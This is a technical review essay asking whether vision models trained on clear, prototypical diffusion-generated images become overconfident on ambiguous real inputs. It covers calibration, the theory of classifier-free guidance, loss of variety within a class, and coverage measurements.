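# Do typical-looking generated training images make vision models overconfident on ambiguous real inputs?

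## What does the claim say, and what does it mean for a model to be overconfident?

Image classifiers sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and object detectors do the same for each object in a scene. Both learn from large collections of labelled pictures. Photographs are expensive to collect and label, so since 2022 a growing number of researchers have tried training on images from text-to-image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. These generators tend to produce *prototypical images*, which are clear, typical pictures of a class, with the object fully visible and hard to mistake for anything else. The worry is that such pictures seldom include the occlusion, clutter, blur and borderline cases of real scenes, so a vision model trained on them gives confident answers even when a real input is too ambiguous to justify them.

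A cyclist passes behind a parked van at dusk, and an approaching car's camera records only a dark rounded shape above the van's bonnet and the arc of one wheel beyond its bumper. The car's detector learned about cyclists largely from generated pictures, nearly all of which show a whole, well-lit rider. Suppose 60% of the scenes that would look like this to the camera contain a cyclist, 30% a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and 10% a parked bicycle with a bag on its saddle. Those shares are the image's *true class probabilities*. A detector that assigned 0.6 to "cyclist" would match the true probability, while one that assigned 0.97 would be overconfident, even though "cyclist" is the best single guess.

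### From scores to confidence

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Scores of 3 for cyclist, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for parked bicycle become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest probability, 0.84, is the model's *confidence*. If every score doubles, the model gives the same answer, but its confidence rises to 0.98. The formula does not ensure that confidence matches how often the model is right.

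A model is *calibrated* when its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be correct. A model is overconfident on a group of inputs when its confidence on them exceeds its accuracy. The usual summary measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

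Showing that a model's confidence was too high takes many similar inputs or knowledge of the true class probability. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show two photographs that a network misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 88%. These errors alone don't show overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 17 in 100 of the predictions it makes with 83% confidence.

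Neural networks are not all overconfident, although that was a fair assumption in 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network with a 110-layer one on a benchmark of 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without the convolutional design of earlier networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models tended towards underconfidence on familiar test images. Among these models, ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while a less accurate Vision Transformer (81.8%) had an ECE of 0.038.

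The claim about generated training images therefore cannot rest on a general tendency of neural networks to be overconfident. Testing it requires comparing two models of the same design, one trained on generated images and one on photographs, and the comparison must include difficult inputs in particular. A model can be calibrated or underconfident on average over a test set of mostly easy photographs and still be much too confident on the few hard ones.

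Confidence matters because other parts of a system act on it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently predict whether an obstacle is present. Detectors also use confidence internally. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, describes a common two-stage design: the detector proposes between a thousand and a million boxes that might contain an object, scores each one, discards those with low scores, and then classifies the rest. The detector can therefore fail on the cyclist behind the van in two ways. It may keep the box and label it "pedestrian" with 0.97 confidence, or it may discard the box early, so that later parts of the system receive no confidence score for it.

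The *decision boundary* is the set of all inputs where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. Imagine a row of a hundred photographs that runs from a plain delivery van, through vans with a roof vent, a side window or a folded awning, to a fully fitted camper. Somewhere along the row, the classifier's answer switches from "van" to "camper". A model can put the boundary in the wrong place, and it can also make the change too abrupt, moving from 0.99 "van" to 0.99 "camper" within two photographs when people's opinions would shift gradually over thirty. If the training set holds only plain vans and finished campers, many different boundaries fit it equally well. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate this with toy data, where several classifiers agree on every training example but disagree about the space in between.

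### How a generator makes a labelled picture

Most current text-to-image generators are *diffusion models*. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method. Developers add a little random noise to real pictures, over and over, until only noise remains, and train a network to undo one step of this at a time. To make a new picture, they start from fresh noise and apply the network repeatedly, giving it a text caption at every step so that the result matches the description. The picture emerges gradually, with coarse structure first and fine detail later. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this as the main contrast with older generators that went from noise to picture in a single step.

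In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) built a training set by prompting Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, with the class names of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled web photographs. They labelled each generated image with the class name used to prompt it. A classifier trained only on such images, made with somewhat richer prompts, placed the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.3% of real ImageNet photographs across 1,000 classes. A model with a standard design that is trained on generated images instead of real ones is called a *synthetic clone*.

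A generated image takes its label from the prompt, so the label is wrong when the picture doesn't match the prompt. When Sariyildiz and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for "papillon", a dog breed in ImageNet, they got butterflies labeled as dogs until they added a description to the prompt. The label is also a *hard label*, which gives all the probability to a single class. A generated picture that came out half cyclist, half pedestrian would still be labeled 100% cyclist if that was the prompt.

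Better prompts fixed many of the wrong meanings and added some variety of pose and viewpoint. But Sariyildiz and colleagues noted that the object still tended to be centred and to dominate the frame, whereas the real photographs showed more varied settings and often several objects of the same class. Variety also depends partly on the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the generator follows the prompt. When they lowered it from the default of 7.5 to 2.0, the images became more diverse but slightly worse in visual quality.

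### Three ways an image can be difficult

Some images lack the evidence needed to tell what they show. The van covers most of the cyclist, and the dusk hides detail in the rest. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a partly blotted-out two-digit number that could be 41 or 11. Poor focus and low resolution also remove evidence, so a ship that is easy to recognise in the original photograph may be unrecognisable in a thumbnail.

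Other images are sharp and complete, but their classes overlap. A van with a bed and a stove in the back is arguably also a camper, and a closer look will not settle the question. The Tübingen textbook has a photograph of a desk labeled "desk", although "screen" and "coffee mug" are also permitted answers. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) point to skin lesions that dermatologists legitimately classify in different ways. They argue that such disagreement is part of the task, not an annotation error to correct.

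An *ambiguous input* is an image to which careful people would give different labels. Its correct answer is a probability distribution over classes. Tao and colleagues show that a model checked against one majority label per image can look well calibrated and still be overconfident on the images people disagree about.

A velomobile, a pedal-driven tricycle inside a streamlined shell, is difficult for another reason. It can be in full view in good light and clearly belong to one category, but a detector whose training set contained no velomobiles has no basis for an answer. Changed conditions can cause the same problem with ordinary objects, as when a self-driving car trained mostly on daylight video has to drive at night.

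Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty lies in the data, so even someone with unlimited examples could give only probabilities, as with a coin toss. It includes uncertainty from missing evidence and overlapping classes. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information removes it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look it up in a dictionary. Uncertainty about the velomobile is also epistemic.

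The distinction depends on what counts as the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when described by one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Likewise, the rider can never be identified from the single frame of the van at dusk, but may be identifiable from a frame taken a second later, when the bicycle is clear of the van.

The half-hidden cyclist is difficult for a detector trained on prototypical images because the picture is ambiguous and the training set had no pictures like it. The claim depends on both conditions. More training pictures of half-hidden cyclists would not show who is behind the van, but they could train the detector to give roughly the right confidence, about 0.6.

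A probability alone does not distinguish the two sorts of uncertainty. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast, and that answers 50% for a whole batch of scans. Every scan may be a toss-up, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. The model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense in both cases.

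### Wrong, overconfident, or blind to the unfamiliar

Overconfidence is different from being wrong and from failing to detect an unfamiliar input. A model is wrong when its top answer is not the true class, which can happen even if it is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated detector that assigns "cyclist" a confidence of 0.6 in scenes like the one at the van will be wrong four times in ten. It is overconfident if it assigns 0.97 in those scenes, even when a cyclist does appear. It fails to detect an unfamiliar input when it is as confident about the velomobile as about an everyday bicycle. A test set of familiar classes will not reveal this last failure, however well calibrated the model is on it.

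*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy, calibration and the ability to spot unfamiliar images in synthetic clones, which are models trained on generated images. The less accurate clones were not always worse on the other two measures. One clone of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, was trained on 371 million generated images. It classified 55% of the unaltered test images correctly, against 68% for a CLIP trained on 400 million real ones, but the two were about equally well calibrated and about equally good at spotting unfamiliar images. A smaller clone, a ResNet-50 classifier, also did badly at spotting unfamiliar images. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it accepted 86% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 60% for the same network trained on photographs. Lower accuracy in a clone is therefore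 weak evidence of overconfidence.

### The claim as a chain

Put in order, the argument has four links.

| Link | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Image generators make few ambiguous images. | Why do image generators favour clear, typical images? |
| 2. Training sets built from their output therefore lack such images. | How much narrower are generated training sets than real ones? |
| 3. A model trained on such a set learns probabilities that are too sharp, or a decision boundary in a region where it had no examples. | Why would missing ambiguous images make a classifier too sure of itself? |
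| 4. Real ambiguous inputs then receive confident answers. | How can confidence on ambiguous images be checked? (methods); Are models trained on generated images overconfident on difficult real images? (results); What is known for vehicles and robots? (driving and robotics) |

The section "Can generated ambiguous images correct the overconfidence?" covers the remedy, which also tests link 3. If the lack of ambiguous images in training causes the overconfidence, adding them should reduce it.

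In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the output of thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 and tested them on real photographs. The newer generators made better-looking pictures and followed prompts more closely, but training on their pictures tended to give *lower* accuracy. The researchers attribute much of the decline to a narrow, aesthetically pleasing range of pictures, which bears on links 1 and 2. For link 3, they propose comparing two classifiers. If one trained on photographs is much more accurate on generated pictures than one trained on generated pictures is on photographs, the generated classes probably sit too far apart and miss the complicated boundaries between real ones. All of these measurements are of accuracy, whereas the claim is about confidence.

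The same work found that fine texture differs between generated pictures and photographs, and that this difference lowers accuracy. A clone could be overconfident on the cyclist behind the van because of texture rather than the shortage of ambiguous images, so evidence for link 4 does not by itself confirm link 3. No published experiment appears to follow all four links from generator to confident answer.

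## Why do image generators favour clear, typical images?

According to *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), a basic diffusion model produces pictures with the same distribution as its training set if its estimates are correct and it removes the noise in enough small steps. If 4% of the training photographs captioned "van" show a vehicle halfway between a van and a camper, about 4% of the generated vans would too. People often say that generated pictures look tidy because diffusion models produce the most likely images, but this is wrong for a basic model.

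Image generators learn from photographs that people chose to take and upload, and people seldom upload a dark shape behind a van with the caption "cyclist". A training set of real web photographs has the same shortage of ambiguous images, so if generated sets are more prototypical than real ones, the difference must come from how developers build and run the generators.

A set of images can be varied without being ambiguous. For example, ten thousand pictures can show vans of every colour, from every angle and in every country, with each one unmistakably a van. A process that reduces variety removes ambiguous pictures only if they happen to be among the unusual ones, whereas a process that acts on ambiguity removes them because they are hard to classify, and can leave the range of colours and angles unchanged.

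### Guidance and its formula

Developers rarely use the basic sampler because its pictures are often poor. The network has learned some regions of picture space badly, and the basic sampler sometimes lands in them. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance raises the precision of DiT-XL/2, a generator of ImageNet classes, from 0.67 to 0.83 (precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones). Its recall, the share of real pictures that have a generated lookalike, falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

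Guidance changes the direction in which the sampler moves at each step. Mathematicians call the basic direction a *score*: the change to the noisy picture that would raise its probability fastest. The network estimates two scores at every step, one for pictures in general, s(x), and one for pictures that match the caption c, s(x | c). The sampler then follows

guided score = s(x) + w · [s(x | c) − s(x)]

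where w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the caption has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula reduces to the caption's own score. Above 1 the sampler overshoots, moving further in the direction that separates captioned pictures from pictures in general. The Stable Diffusion default that Sariyildiz and colleagues started from was 7.5. Ho and Salimans trained one network to give both scores by hiding the class label in a random 10 or 20% of training examples. They and several later researchers count guidance from 0 instead of 1, so all scales below have 1 added where necessary.

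Bayes' rule explains what the bracket does. The ratio of p(x | c) to p(x) is proportional to p(c | x), the probability that picture x belongs to class c. The difference between the two scores is therefore the direction in which the picture becomes easier to recognise as c. Ho and Salimans describe this as the gradient of an "implicit classifier", one that nobody trained separately. If a sampler followed the formula perfectly, one would expect it to produce each picture with a probability proportional to

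p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ

Suppose two scenes are equally common among all pictures. One shows a whole, well-lit rider who is a cyclist with probability 0.99, and the other shows a shape behind a van at dusk that is a cyclist with probability 0.6. The prompt "cyclist" would produce the clear scene 1.65 times as often as the ambiguous one at guidance weight w = 1, and about 43 times as often at w = 7.5. Because guidance in this idealised form penalises only ambiguity, raising w would not make a cyclist in a carnival costume rarer relative to the ordinary rider, however rare the costume, as long as both were equally recognisable as cyclists.

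Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet generators at two image sizes, using 50,000 generated images per setting. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception Score rises when a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes.

| Guidance scale w | FID, 64×64 pixels | Inception Score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 pixels | Inception Score, 128×128 |
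|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance brought the generated collection closer to the real one, and more took it steadily further away, while the Inception Score kept rising. Guidance doesn't change which classes the researchers ask for, so the rise mostly reflects more confident classifications. This is fairly direct evidence that guided pictures are less ambiguous, at least to a classifier. It doesn't show how many of the lost pictures were ambiguous in the way real scenes are, because a classifier also gives uncertain predictions for malformed pictures. Guidance scales also don't transfer exactly to text prompts, though a default of 7.5 is far above 1.1 or 1.3.

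### Sampling paths and the decision boundary

*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) shows guidance moving samples away from the decision boundary in a simple dataset where each data point is a single number. One class clusters tightly around +1 and the other around −1, so the boundary is at 0. Zhao and Schwing trained a diffusion model on these numbers and traced each sample's path from noise to its final value. Without guidance, the paths were nearly straight. Larger guidance scales bent them outwards, away from 0, and the distortion was already marked at w = 2.5. Every run used the same trained model and starting noise, so only the guidance scale can explain the difference.

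They ran the same test on an older method, *classifier guidance*, in which a separately trained classifier steers generation. When they replaced a flexible classifier with a linear one, the paths changed completely, although the diffusion model and the noise were the same. They concluded that classifier guidance with a good classifier and a large scale can avoid the ambiguous areas entirely, and that classifier-free guidance also steers away from them.

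The experiment shows the direction in which guidance pushes samples, but not what share of borderline pictures a real class would lose. Each class has a spread of only 0.05 around a centre one unit from the boundary, so the data held almost no borderline cases to lose. Zhao and Schwing also found that more guidance worsened the match with real pictures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one generator, the FID rose from 6.2 at w = 1.25 to 46.4 at w = 2.75. They take this as a sign that the ten classes overlap little, so guidance has nothing to correct. If they are right, guidance is most useful to developers where classes overlap, which is also where ambiguous pictures come from.

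*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier, mathematical version of the result. It studied Gaussian mixtures, in which each class is a cloud of points that thins out from its centre, and gave the sampler the exact scores. It defined classification confidence as the probability, under the mixture itself, that a finished sample belongs to the requested class. This corresponds to the true class probability in the cyclist example, so the theorem is about ambiguity and doesn't depend on how well a classifier is trained.

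They prove that if a guided and an unguided path start from the same noise, the guided one has at least as high a true class probability at every step. As the scale grows, that probability tends to 1. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Every class has some chance of occurring.
- All the clouds are round and have the same spread.
- Measured from some common reference point, the centres of the clouds lie in nearly perpendicular directions.

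The third is less restrictive than it sounds, because centres scattered at random in a space with many dimensions usually satisfy it, and the proof doesn't need it when there are only two classes. The result covers both common sampling methods, one deterministic and one that adds fresh noise at each step.

In a second theorem, Wu and colleagues show that guidance never increases the differential entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the samples are scattered. The theorem only requires the clouds to have the same shape, which can be stretched, and their centres can be anywhere. The proof covers only the deterministic sampler.

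The assumption about directions matters with three or more classes. Wu and colleagues placed three clouds in a row, with centres at −μ, 0 and +μ, and guided the sampler towards the middle one. With weak guidance, the samples gathered more tightly around 0. With strong guidance and coarse steps, the middle cloud split in two and the halves moved towards the neighbouring classes. They call this a *phase transition*. Below one threshold of guidance strength, every step brings a sample closer to the centre, and above a second threshold, samples near the centre move outwards. With finer steps, the split appeared only at much stronger guidance, and in the limit of infinitely small steps it disappeared.

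Many real classes lie between two others, like the middle cloud. A camper, for example, shares features with both a delivery van and a motorhome. If an image generator behaved like the three clouds, a strongly guided prompt for "camper" would produce plain vans and motorhomes labelled "camper". The training set would then have wrong labels and still no ambiguous pictures. However, the three clouds are a toy example, and no image experiment by Wu and colleagues shows this split.

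### Where guided samples end up

The theorems of Wu and colleagues describe the guided sampling process itself. The target distribution p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ is a less reliable basis for predicting which images guidance produces, because guided sampling doesn't produce samples from that distribution.

Guidance misses the target because of how it handles noise. A sampler needs a score for every noise level, from pure static to the finished picture. To reach the target, a developer would have to reweight the clean pictures, add noise to the reweighted collection, and use the scores of the result. Guidance instead adds noise to the original collections and then combines their scores. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) starts from this difference to prove that guided sampling misses the target. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) reached the same conclusion for both standard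 samplers in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) points out that their exact calculation covers only one-dimensional Gaussian distributions centred at zero, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that guidance reaches the target.

According to Bradley and Nakkiran, guidance instead alternates between two operations, in the limit of very small steps and for the sampler that adds fresh noise. The first removes some noise as an unguided sampler would, moving the picture towards the ordinary images of the class. The second sharpens the partly denoised picture by nudging it towards a reweighted distribution of the p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ kind at the current noise level.

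Guidance doesn't sample exactly from its target distribution, and in the simplest example from Chidambaram and colleagues, its effect is stronger than the formula suggests. They used two classes that don't overlap, so p(c | x) is 1 for every clean picture of the requested class. One raised to any power is still one, so the target is the same at every guidance scale and guidance should have no effect. Yet as they raised the scale, the samples piled up at the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class. This happens because noise blurs the two classes into each other at intermediate steps, creating a boundary for guidance to push samples away from.

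Guidance therefore thins out the borderline cases and, among equally unmistakable pictures, favours those least like the alternative. Chidambaram and colleagues call these extreme points "archetypes". An archetypal van is the one least like a camper, which need not be the average van, so "typical" is a slightly loose word for what guidance favours.

For overlapping classes, they analysed two Gaussian clouds centred at +1 and −1, each with a spread of 1. About 16% of the positive class lies below 0, and a sample at exactly 0 is equally likely to come from either class. Under strong guidance, almost no samples fall below 0, and nearly all lie beyond a distance that grows with the square root of the guidance scale. A point at 3 belongs to the positive class with a probability above 0.99. They also prove that if the network's scores contain any error, a large enough scale can push samples outside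 the region the real data occupies. This fits the distorted, oversaturated pictures that users get from very high settings.

In practice, guidance appears to distort the distribution of generated images. DiT-XL/2's recall fell by 0.10 under guidance, and the FID of Ho and Salimans's 64×64 generator worsened from 1.80 to 26.22 at a scale of only 5. One theoretical result suggests that the distortion should be negligible for images, because they have so many dimensions. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) reports that Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues proved that guided sampling recovers the ordinary distribution of the class as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, although the mean and variance shift when the number is finite.

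### Loss of variety within a class

The theories described so far model each class as a single cloud or interval, but a real class can contain several distinct groups of images. Images of vans, for example, include builders' vans on a street, ice-cream vans at a beach and vans with mattresses in the back. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, model the images of one class as several tight clusters, called modes, inside a single broad cloud that represents all images. They find that guidance has a different effect at each of three stages of sampling.

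In the first stage of generation, the picture is mostly noise and the score reflects only the class average. Guidance pulls every sample towards a point w times as far from the centre of the data as that average, where w is the guidance scale. Common modes dominate the average, so samples drift towards them.

In the second stage the modes separate, and each sample settles into one. Guidance is nearly neutral at this stage. Jin and colleagues prove that in a class with two modes, samples that enter a certain region stay with the weaker mode, and this region doesn't shrink as the guidance scale rises. Few samples enter it, because the first stage has already moved them elsewhere.

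In the last stage, the noise is almost gone and each sample moves toward the centre of its mode. Guidance strengthens that pull, so samples that start this stage close together end up closer than they would without it. Pose, texture and other fine details become more uniform.

They then checked the two losses on large image generators. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps gave mostly rooms with big windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and palettes. To test the last stage, they started from identical noise, added small random changes halfway through, and compared the finished pictures. The mean squared difference between pictures was 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with low guidance throughout. In one futuristic city scene, the flying cars were nearly identical under strong late guidance.

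Their numerical evidence for the loss of variety is weaker than these pictures suggest. With constant guidance and ten steps, their diversity score showed no clear decline: it was 1.066 at w = 3, 1.105 at w = 7 and 1.081 at w = 9. A schedule with weak guidance at the beginning and end and strong guidance in the middle scored 1.223 at w = 9, so timing seems to matter. The table has no unguided baseline, and distortions at high scales may count as diversity in the score.

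Jin and colleagues' model leaves out rival classes, so it has no decision boundary. Their theorems are about variety. The first stage would remove ambiguous pictures only to the extent that they form an uncommon mode, as half-hidden cyclists probably do among pictures of cyclists.

The same is true of *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which questions the usual account of guidance more broadly. That account assumes that the captionless network models every class in detail, so that subtracting its score isolates the requested class. Pfrommer and colleagues object that captionless networks produce much worse images in practice, so they treat the captionless distribution as one blurred cloud and the captioned one as several clusters around it. They then solve for the guided result exactly.

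In this solution, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall average by w, which exaggerates the cluster's distinctive features. It also concentrates samples around a single picture, the one generated from a starting noise of exactly zero. This concentration has a limit, and Pfrommer and colleagues found partial collapse when they tested pretrained image generators.

Zhao and Schwing interpret the bracket in the formula as roughly how recognisable the class is, so guidance removes ambiguity. Pfrommer and colleagues interpret it as largely the gap between a good network and a poor one. Both could be true of the same generator. Autoguidance, a variant of guidance, offers a way to tell them apart because it replaces the captionless network with a weaker network that also sees the caption. The difference between those two networks should contain much less information about rival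 classes. If autoguidance kept more borderline vans than standard guidance at the same picture quality, the push away from class boundaries would be the main reason those vans go missing.

### Prompts, tuning, distillation and filters

The simplest prompt for a training picture is a bare class name, which leaves everything else to the generator. Richer prompts gave Sariyildiz and colleagues more variety, and they can also add some of what makes real scenes difficult. For example, "a van half hidden by a hedge at dusk" specifies occlusion and poor light, and guidance then favours pictures that match the whole description. But the prompt still names the class, so guidance also favours pictures in which the van is recognisable. Bare prompts therefore reduce variety, including the variety of settings, but it is mostly guidance that removes doubt about the class.

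Developers also tune finished generators to raise a score that predicts which pictures people will like. This plausibly makes the pictures less varied, because the score rates one picture at a time and doesn't reward a varied collection, so a generator can raise it by making the same attractive picture again and again. The evidence for this is indirect. Tuning could explain the narrowing that Adamkiewicz and colleagues blamed for the decline of newer generators, but those generators differ from older ones in many other ways too.

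The effect of tuning on ambiguity depends on what the raters were judging. A misty photograph of a half-visible cyclist might do well on looks, but it would probably lose to a clear one on how well it matches the word "cyclist". Jin and colleagues used ImageReward, a scoring model trained on human preferences. With constant guidance, its score fell from 0.894 to 0.223 as guidance strength rose from w = 3 to w = 9. Their low-high-low schedule reached 0.950 at w = 7, with a higher diversity score than constant guidance. Images can therefore suit human preferences and still be varied, though tuning gives developers no particular reason to preserve the variety.

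Distillation trains a fast network to imitate a slower one. Standard guidance runs the network twice at every step, once with the caption and once without, so developers have a strong incentive to distil the guided result into a network that needs only one run. Tang and colleagues note that some prominent generators come in distilled versions that take the guidance scale as an extra input. Any pictures that guidance removes from the slower network's output, including ambiguous ones, will also be missing from the distilled network's. If the developers fixed the guidance scale during distillation, a user who switches guidance off still gets guided pictures and may not realise that guidance is why ambiguous ones are missing.

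Building guidance into an image generator doesn't necessarily reduce variety. Tang and colleagues trained a version of DiT-XL/2 to produce guided images directly, without a teacher model. Its recall was 0.66, compared with 0.67 without guidance and 0.57 with standard guidance, and its precision rose to 0.81. Recall is a weak guide to whether ambiguous images are covered, though, because a generator can cover most real images and still miss the few that people disagree about.

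It is less clear whether using few steps is harmful in itself. In the tests by Jin and colleagues at w = 9, constant guidance gave an FID of 80.5 with five steps and 29.1 with twenty, and the split in the three-cloud example also came sooner with coarse steps. Both results come from ordinary samplers run with large steps. A distilled network is trained to take large steps, so it may not be affected in the same way.

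Filtering removes ambiguous pictures most directly. Zhao and Schwing cite Razavi and colleagues, who used an ImageNet classifier to reject generated pictures that it couldn't recognise well. Someone building a training set can do the same, or can use CLIP to discard pictures that match their captions poorly. Suppose the filter keeps a picture only if the classifier gives its label a probability of at least 0.9. It would then discard a faithful picture of the rider behind the van, because a calibrated classifier gives that label only 0.6.

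The filter is useful because it also catches the butterflies that Stable Diffusion produced for "papillon". But low confidence alone can't separate a failed image from one that accurately shows something ambiguous. If the filter's classifier is overconfident, it also lets through some ambiguous images and gives each a single label.

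## How much narrower are generated training sets than real ones?

Training a classifier on generated pictures and testing it on photographs roughly measures how much real variety the pictures lack. Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran this test on thirteen open generators. They had each generator make 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They set the guidance scale to 2.0, well below Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, so the sets should be more varied than what an ordinary user gets. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each set and tested it on photographs of the same classes and on other pictures from the same generator.

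| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on pictures from the same generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
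| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The high scores in the last column rule out a simple failure of training. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures correctly classified nearly all new Qwen-Image pictures but fewer than one in ten photographs. The same network, trained on the same number of photographs of the same classes, reached only 73.0% on new photographs. Qwen-Image's classes are therefore much easier to tell apart than the real ones, either because its vans are more alike or because they are less like its other vehicles. In both cases there is a wide gap between the generated classes, and many of the boundaries that fit the training set would put many real vans on the wrong side.

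Easy separation doesn't explain every low score. Classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images did poorly on photographs and also on that generator's own images, which suggests that many of the images don't match their labels well. Accuracy on photographs was highest with the oldest of the thirteen generators and lowest with the newest, but the decline was uneven, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 beat both full-size 2023 generators.

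The test included three distilled generators, which make a picture in four steps instead of 50. Accuracy on photographs was lower for all three than for the models they were distilled from, falling from 30.5% to 10.3% for SDXL, from 28.2% to 15.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from 19.3% to 16.1% for Flux. For SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, accuracy on the generator's own pictures rose by 16 and 20 points, as one would expect if distillation had made the classes more uniform.

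Object detectors showed the same pattern. They are usually scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures both how well they find objects and how accurately they place the boxes. On photographs, a detector trained on photographs scored 20.2, compared with 11.9 for one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures and 3.1 for one trained on Qwen-Image pictures. The Qwen-Image detector scored 69.5 on new Qwen-Image pictures. A segmentation model called SAM3 supplied the boxes for both the photographs and the generated pictures, so the test could miss half-hidden objects that SAM3 overlooked.

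Adamkiewicz and colleagues looked at samples and noticed that newer generators often showed the main object clearly in the centre, against a blurry or plain background, which is close to the definition of a prototypical image.

### Coverage and density

Accuracy is only an indirect sign of narrowness. A more direct measure compares where real and generated images lie in *feature space*. A pretrained network turns each image into a point, and images with similar content lie close together. Naeem, Oh and colleagues proposed two scores based on these positions in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Both use a sphere around each real image, just big enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. The *coverage score* is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated image. The *density score*, which is not a probability density, is the number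 of spheres a generated image falls into, averaged over all generated images and divided by k.

Suppose there are ten photographs of vans and k is 3. Six show ordinary vans and lie close together. The other four show a van behind a hedge, one in fog, one cut off by the edge of the frame, and one half converted into a camper. These four lie far from the six and from one another. Three generators make ten pictures each.

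| Where the ten generated pictures lie | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| All in the middle of the ordinary vans, inside all six of their spheres | 6/10 = 0.6 | (10 × 6)/(3 × 10) = 2.0 |
| Six in that middle, and one beside each unusual photograph, inside its sphere only | 10/10 = 1.0 | (6 × 6 + 4 × 1)/(3 × 10) ≈ 1.3 |
| All far away, because they are cartoons of vans | 0 | 0 |

If density is high and coverage is low, the generated images cluster in part of the range of real images. If both are low, most of the generated images lie outside that range.

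Adamkiewicz and colleagues computed density and coverage on 100,000 images using CLIP features. With class names as prompts, many of the generators whose images produced classifiers with low accuracy on photographs had high density. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density and low coverage, so their images had shifted away from the photographs. Across the generators, accuracy on photographs was higher when coverage was higher and density was lower.

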